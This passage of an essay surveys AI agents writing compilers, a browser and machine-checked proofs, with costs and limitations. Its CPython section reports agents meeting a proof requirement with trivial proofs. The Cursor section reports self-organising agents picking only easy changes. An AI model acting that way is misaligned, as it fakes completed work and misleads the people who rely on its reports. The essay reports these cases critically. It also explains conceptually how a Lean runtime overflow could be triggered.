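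The tests were also the specification. Most came from suites that other people had written for other compilers, whereas VeriMAP's planner wrote its own checks. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the surrounding tools because, he writes, with a poor check "Claude will solve the wrong problem".

The parallel work stalled when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Building the kernel is a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. Otherwise, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files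 at the same time.

Even so, some pairs of files failed when the new compiler compiled both files but worked when it compiled only one, and finding these pairs required a separate search. The method also requires a finished program that already does the same job. A new product rarely has one, though the slow, obviously correct version that de Moura suggests would serve where someone can write it.

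### What the tests missed

The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most suites, but it isn't ready to replace GCC. It still can't compile some projects. Even with every optimisation on, its programs run more slowly than GCC's with every optimisation off, although one agent was assigned to improve their speed. On x86, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode and allows 32 kilobytes of code for that stage. The compiler's output for it exceeds 60 kilobytes, so the compiler hands that stage to GCC.

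Late in the project, agents adding a feature often broke one that already worked. Carlini responded with automatic checks meant to keep such changes out. He then tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but had only partial success, because new features and fixes kept breaking old ones. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who started the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, was generally impressed by the code. One point Willison takes from Lattner's review is that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates implementation.

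The project used nearly 2,000 sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. It cost just under $20,000, not including Carlini's time. That works out at 20 cents and 1,400 output tokens per line of the finished compiler. A line of code is perhaps ten or fifteen tokens long, so nearly all the output must have been reasoning, commands and discarded code.

Carlini, who used to test the security of companies' products by breaking into them, writes that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He worries about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified.

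### A browser with planners and a judge

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had less success with agents that organised themselves. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how the agents claimed tasks in a shared file, using locks to prevent collisions. Some held a lock too long or never released it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected any update based on an outdated copy, which is close to the check-afterwards method that Khan tested. This was more robust, but the agents started making small, safe changes, and none took on the hard tasks.

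The arrangement that worked gave agents different roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks and can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completes its assigned task and submits the changes without consulting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh. Hundreds of workers running at once wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code in close to a week. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, names the browser FastRender and mentions thousands of agents.

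One likely reason equal agents succeeded with the compiler and failed with the browser project is that a failing compiler test is a well-defined task that somebody has already written down. A browser project without such a list needs someone to decide what to do next, and the agents that could choose for themselves chose easy tasks. The two cases don't settle the question, because the companies used different models and different numbers of agents.

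Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. An integrator for hundreds of workers becomes a bottleneck, which may explain why Cursor's experience differs from the results in CooperBench, where pairs of agents did best when one of them combined and tested the work. With only one partner, that agent had little to merge.

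Lin's account provides the browser's source code and a screenshot but no pass rate on any test suite, so it is hard to tell how good the browser is. The judge's verdict is one model's assessment of whether to continue. Cursor's agents also spent over three weeks moving the company's own product from one user-interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's automatic tests, but Lin says it still needed careful review. At 500 changed lines an hour, that review would take one person more than 900 hours.

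Lin puts the agents' token use in the trillions. If all of those tokens went into the browser, each line of code took around a million, counting both what the agents read and what they wrote. The compiler took about 21,000 tokens per line, counted the same way.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

A proof project can also start from other people's tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the start-up Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software.

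A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to some part of a library, such as the function that reads an XML file. A tool called a fuzzer runs it over and over with random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Whoever writes such a test is making a claim, namely that no input should crash this program. Fuzzing checks the claim on as many inputs as time allows. The project turned it into a theorem:

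$$\forall b.\;\; |b| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the program exits normally on input } b$$

Here b is any string of bytes and |b| is its length. "Exits normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test enters the library, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

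Basing the specification on an existing test avoids much of the difficulty with specifications discussed in earlier sections. The agent that writes the proof doesn't choose what to prove. Somebody wrote the test for a different purpose, and it is short enough to read.

The specification is modest. As with VERDICT's X.509 parser, the proof covers crashes but not whether the output is correct. Assertions in the test can add some correctness properties. For example, if a fuzz test for a compression library compressed the input, decompressed the result and asserted that it matched the original, the theorem would include that property too.

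Claude wrote the proofs about the compiled program, meaning the actual processor instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. A Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, or around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. (Keles, whose essay comes up below, speaks of a billion lines for the project as a whole.)

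These proof attempts also exposed bugs, because a false theorem cannot be proved. OpenNET reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, and attackers can often exploit it. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version. Users get that version only after the maintainers accept the fix and a new release reaches them.

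### What the 239 theorems assume

The theorems cover particular programs compiled for RISC-V, a fairly new and simple processor design. Each program is a single file that includes all its library code. It runs in one thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. OpenNET notes that the proofs therefore don't cover problems with threads, libraries loaded at run time or misbehaving hardware.

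Few people use these libraries in that form. Malte Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Most people also load them at run time with glibc, the usual C standard library on Linux, while the proofs use a simpler alternative called musl. Compiling the same source code for a laptop produces different instructions, to which no theorem applies.

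The proofs are still strong evidence about the source code, because a memory error in C will usually show up on any processor. But they are not a guarantee for the laptop version, because number sizes and the choice of optimised routines differ between machines.

Leip's company, Zellic, is working with a partner, V12, on proofs for x86 programs that use glibc. The function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, shows how much harder that is. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it has 14 instructions and four jumps. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimised for speed. Even a very simple program runs such code, since glibc calls `strcmp` during startup.

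The first published result, in Lean, covers a small program from launch to exit, including start-up, memory allocation, input and output. Every run that reaches the program's main function must end in the specified way. The theorem allows runs to crash during glibc's start-up but limits what they may do before crashing. It assumes one specific model of processor, a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program.

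In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied the same approach to Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents in its AlphaProof Code system wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million lines, though the two figures may count different files. The verified property covers much more than the absence of crashes, because an error in the code can undo the security of a sound protocol without any visible fault. However, the proof applies to a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not to Signal's whole library, so it doesn't cover group chats.

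All three projects replace trust in a compiler with trust in a model of the machine and the operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, approves of this, since one model can serve programs in every language, but considers the remaining trusted part "still huge". He would like people to say which properties of which program have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". When a verification took experts years, he argues, readers could assume that the experts had not picked a trivial property, because their reputations depended on it. Agents have removed that assurance by making proofs easy to produce.

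### Copying CPython into Lean

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) shows how easily agents pick trivial properties to prove. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean and prove properties of the copies.

The first attempt required at least one proof about every function, and the agents produced them. A separate review then rejected more than half of the functions it examined, and in one file it accepted just 21%. All the proofs were correct, but a typical one showed only that if a function that counts the numbers in a range returns anything, the answer is at least zero, which also holds for a function that always crashes.

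The second attempt put each function through four steps:

1. An agent copies the function into Lean line by line, including its error messages.
2. Ordinary code runs the copy and the real Python side by side on at least 50,000 awkward inputs. If they ever disagree, the copy is wrong.
3. The agent states a property that should always be true and proves it, or proves that it is false.
4. A second agent, which did none of the work, tries to think of a broken version of the function that would pass the same proof. If it finds one, the function doesn't count.

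The last step checks the same thing as planting bugs, but a model has to make the judgment. In the file that implements Python's types, the reviewer accepted none of 142 functions in the first round, 2 in the second and 41 in the third. By the fifth round, it had accepted 135. The number of accepted functions sometimes fell, because if the reviewer later finds that a proof misdescribes real Python, that proof and every result built on it lose their acceptance. In one file, the number fell from 34 to 29 in a single round.

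By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, or about 16% of CPython. The Lean files contained 613,318 lines, roughly 150 for each accepted function. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

A copy can match the original on 50,000 inputs and still differ on others. Andrews and Zhang therefore also run every accepted statement against real Python, which exposed several valid proofs of false claims. One proof, about the code that writes JSON, was valid only because requests for memory always succeed in the copy.

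In a project by Anthropic and Theorem, according to OpenNET, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved with Verus that it follows CPython's semantics. To check the result, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The outputs matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, which would come to several hundred programs, were known edge cases.

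### A bug beneath lean-zip

Ten agents built lean-zip, the compression library that de Moura uses as his main example, and proved that decompression undoes compression. This is a stronger specification than any crash test. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) recounts an attempt to break the library in the spring of 2026.

The author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent look for bugs in the remaining code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses of older compression software. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover.

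The first is in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, and nobody had proved anything about that code. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it. The reader tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number, so a 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed it. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the number with the archive's real size.

The second is in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, where the extra 24 hold a header. Computers usually store such sizes in 64 bits, so a sum that reaches 2⁶⁴ starts again from zero. For the largest possible n, this gives

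$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \;=\; 2^{64} + 23 \;\longrightarrow\; 23.$$

The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program can then write almost unlimited data into them. A malicious archive can trigger this because the unverified archive reader passes on whatever size it finds. The fault affected every version of Lean up to then, and a fix was under way when the post appeared.

Hoare had listed this behaviour, a number that wraps round to zero, among the things a proof about a program assumes won't cause trouble. Lean's kernel was not involved in the bug, so a second kernel would not have caught it. A proof about the compiled program, like those for the fuzz tests, would have had to cover the faulty function, since the runtime is part of what gets executed, but it would also have been far longer.

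The 105 million fuzzing runs mostly tested for crashes and memory errors, so they are weak evidence that the compressed data was right. The theorem is much better evidence of that. kirancodes.me compares this result to an earlier test of CompCert, a C compiler whose central stages people had proved correct by hand. In 2011, random testing found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

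### How much guidance the agents needed

When Claude Code was new, the verification company Galois tried it on proofs in interactive theorem provers such as Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps without help but needed a human expert to guide the work as a "project manager". Even that surprised the author, because experts find such proofs slow and error-prone.

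Agents have since worked alone for far longer. According to Anthropic, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Buzzard later compiled took 11 days of largely autonomous work and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. But a mathematical theorem comes with a settled statement and much of its proof already in print. In software projects, people still do a good deal of work, mostly deciding what counts as correct. Carlini built tests, Andrews and Zhang changed what their reviewer asked for, and Leip describes the x86 framework as a combination of frontier models and expert guidance.

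Bug-finding seems to need the least supervision. In the formalisation of the Claude Agent SDK, a couple of short prompts were enough, but Tolmach and Klaus stress that such a run does not show whether the code is correct.

### Which projects get published

Nearly all these accounts come from companies that sell the models or tools involved. These companies have little reason to report failures, so nobody can work out a success rate from the projects they describe. Lin mentions several more experiments that were still running when he wrote.

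The target programs also suit the method. C compilers have excellent test suites and a reference to compare with, the libraries in OSS-Fuzz already had fuzz tests, and the correctness of compression can be stated as a one-line theorem. An application for booking meeting rooms has none of these advantages, so a team building one with agents has no reason to expect similar results.

Some authors give enough detail to partly correct for this. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, which would let others see where the method fails. Andrews and Zhang report that their first attempt failed and that they have not finished 84% of CPython.

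Another weakness is that nobody repeated these projects with only one thing changed. Carlini comes closest, because he has given the compiler task to each model in the Claude 4 series. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. This suggests the model mattered a great deal, perhaps more than how the agents divided the work, although his tools may also have improved between attempts.

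### What proofs cost

Before agents, the cost of verification was mostly expert labour. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the operating-system kernel from the first section, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of verified code per person per year. The table compares proof lengths.

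| Project | Author of the proofs | What they establish | Length of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | People | The compiler preserves a program's meaning | 8 lines per line of code |
| seL4 | People | The kernel meets its specification | 23 lines per line of code |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries | Claude | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | 33 lines per instruction |

The figure for CompCert comes from Dafny's developers (2025). A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are considerably longer than the other two for a much simpler property. Part of the extra length comes from working on machine code. Agents also don't need to keep a proof short when nobody will read it.

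Length still matters to whoever has to recheck the proof. The OSS-Fuzz proofs total more than ten times the length of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was too large for Buzzard's computer, though they split into separate pieces. Necula's idea of a proof that is hard to find but quick to check works only if the proof is a manageable size.

The time proofs take has fallen sharply. In July 2025, people at category.xyz spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that any transaction the Monad blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof was about a model of the software, and agents were much less useful for such work then. By the autumn of 2026, Zellic had published the first full proof from its x86 project about six weeks after starting the project, and Opus 5.5 was proving short VeriContest theorems for a median of $1.20 each.

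Hickey used SaltBench, a benchmark of his own, to measure how much proofs add to the cost of writing code. An agent wrote five Rust components with and without instructions to specify and verify its own code, and Hickey checked the results with a hidden test suite. Verification raised the cost of all five components, to at most 2.89 times the ordinary cost, and three stayed below 1.4 times. Hickey used one model and three runs per condition, and he warns that the limit of 2.89 applies to these components and not to larger ones.

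The figures are harder to interpret because the agent also wrote the specifications. A component might have a low premium because its specification was weak and therefore easy to prove. SWE-Proof's audit showed how often agents' own specifications leave out required behaviour. A developer who paid people to write or check the specifications would have to add that cost to the premium.
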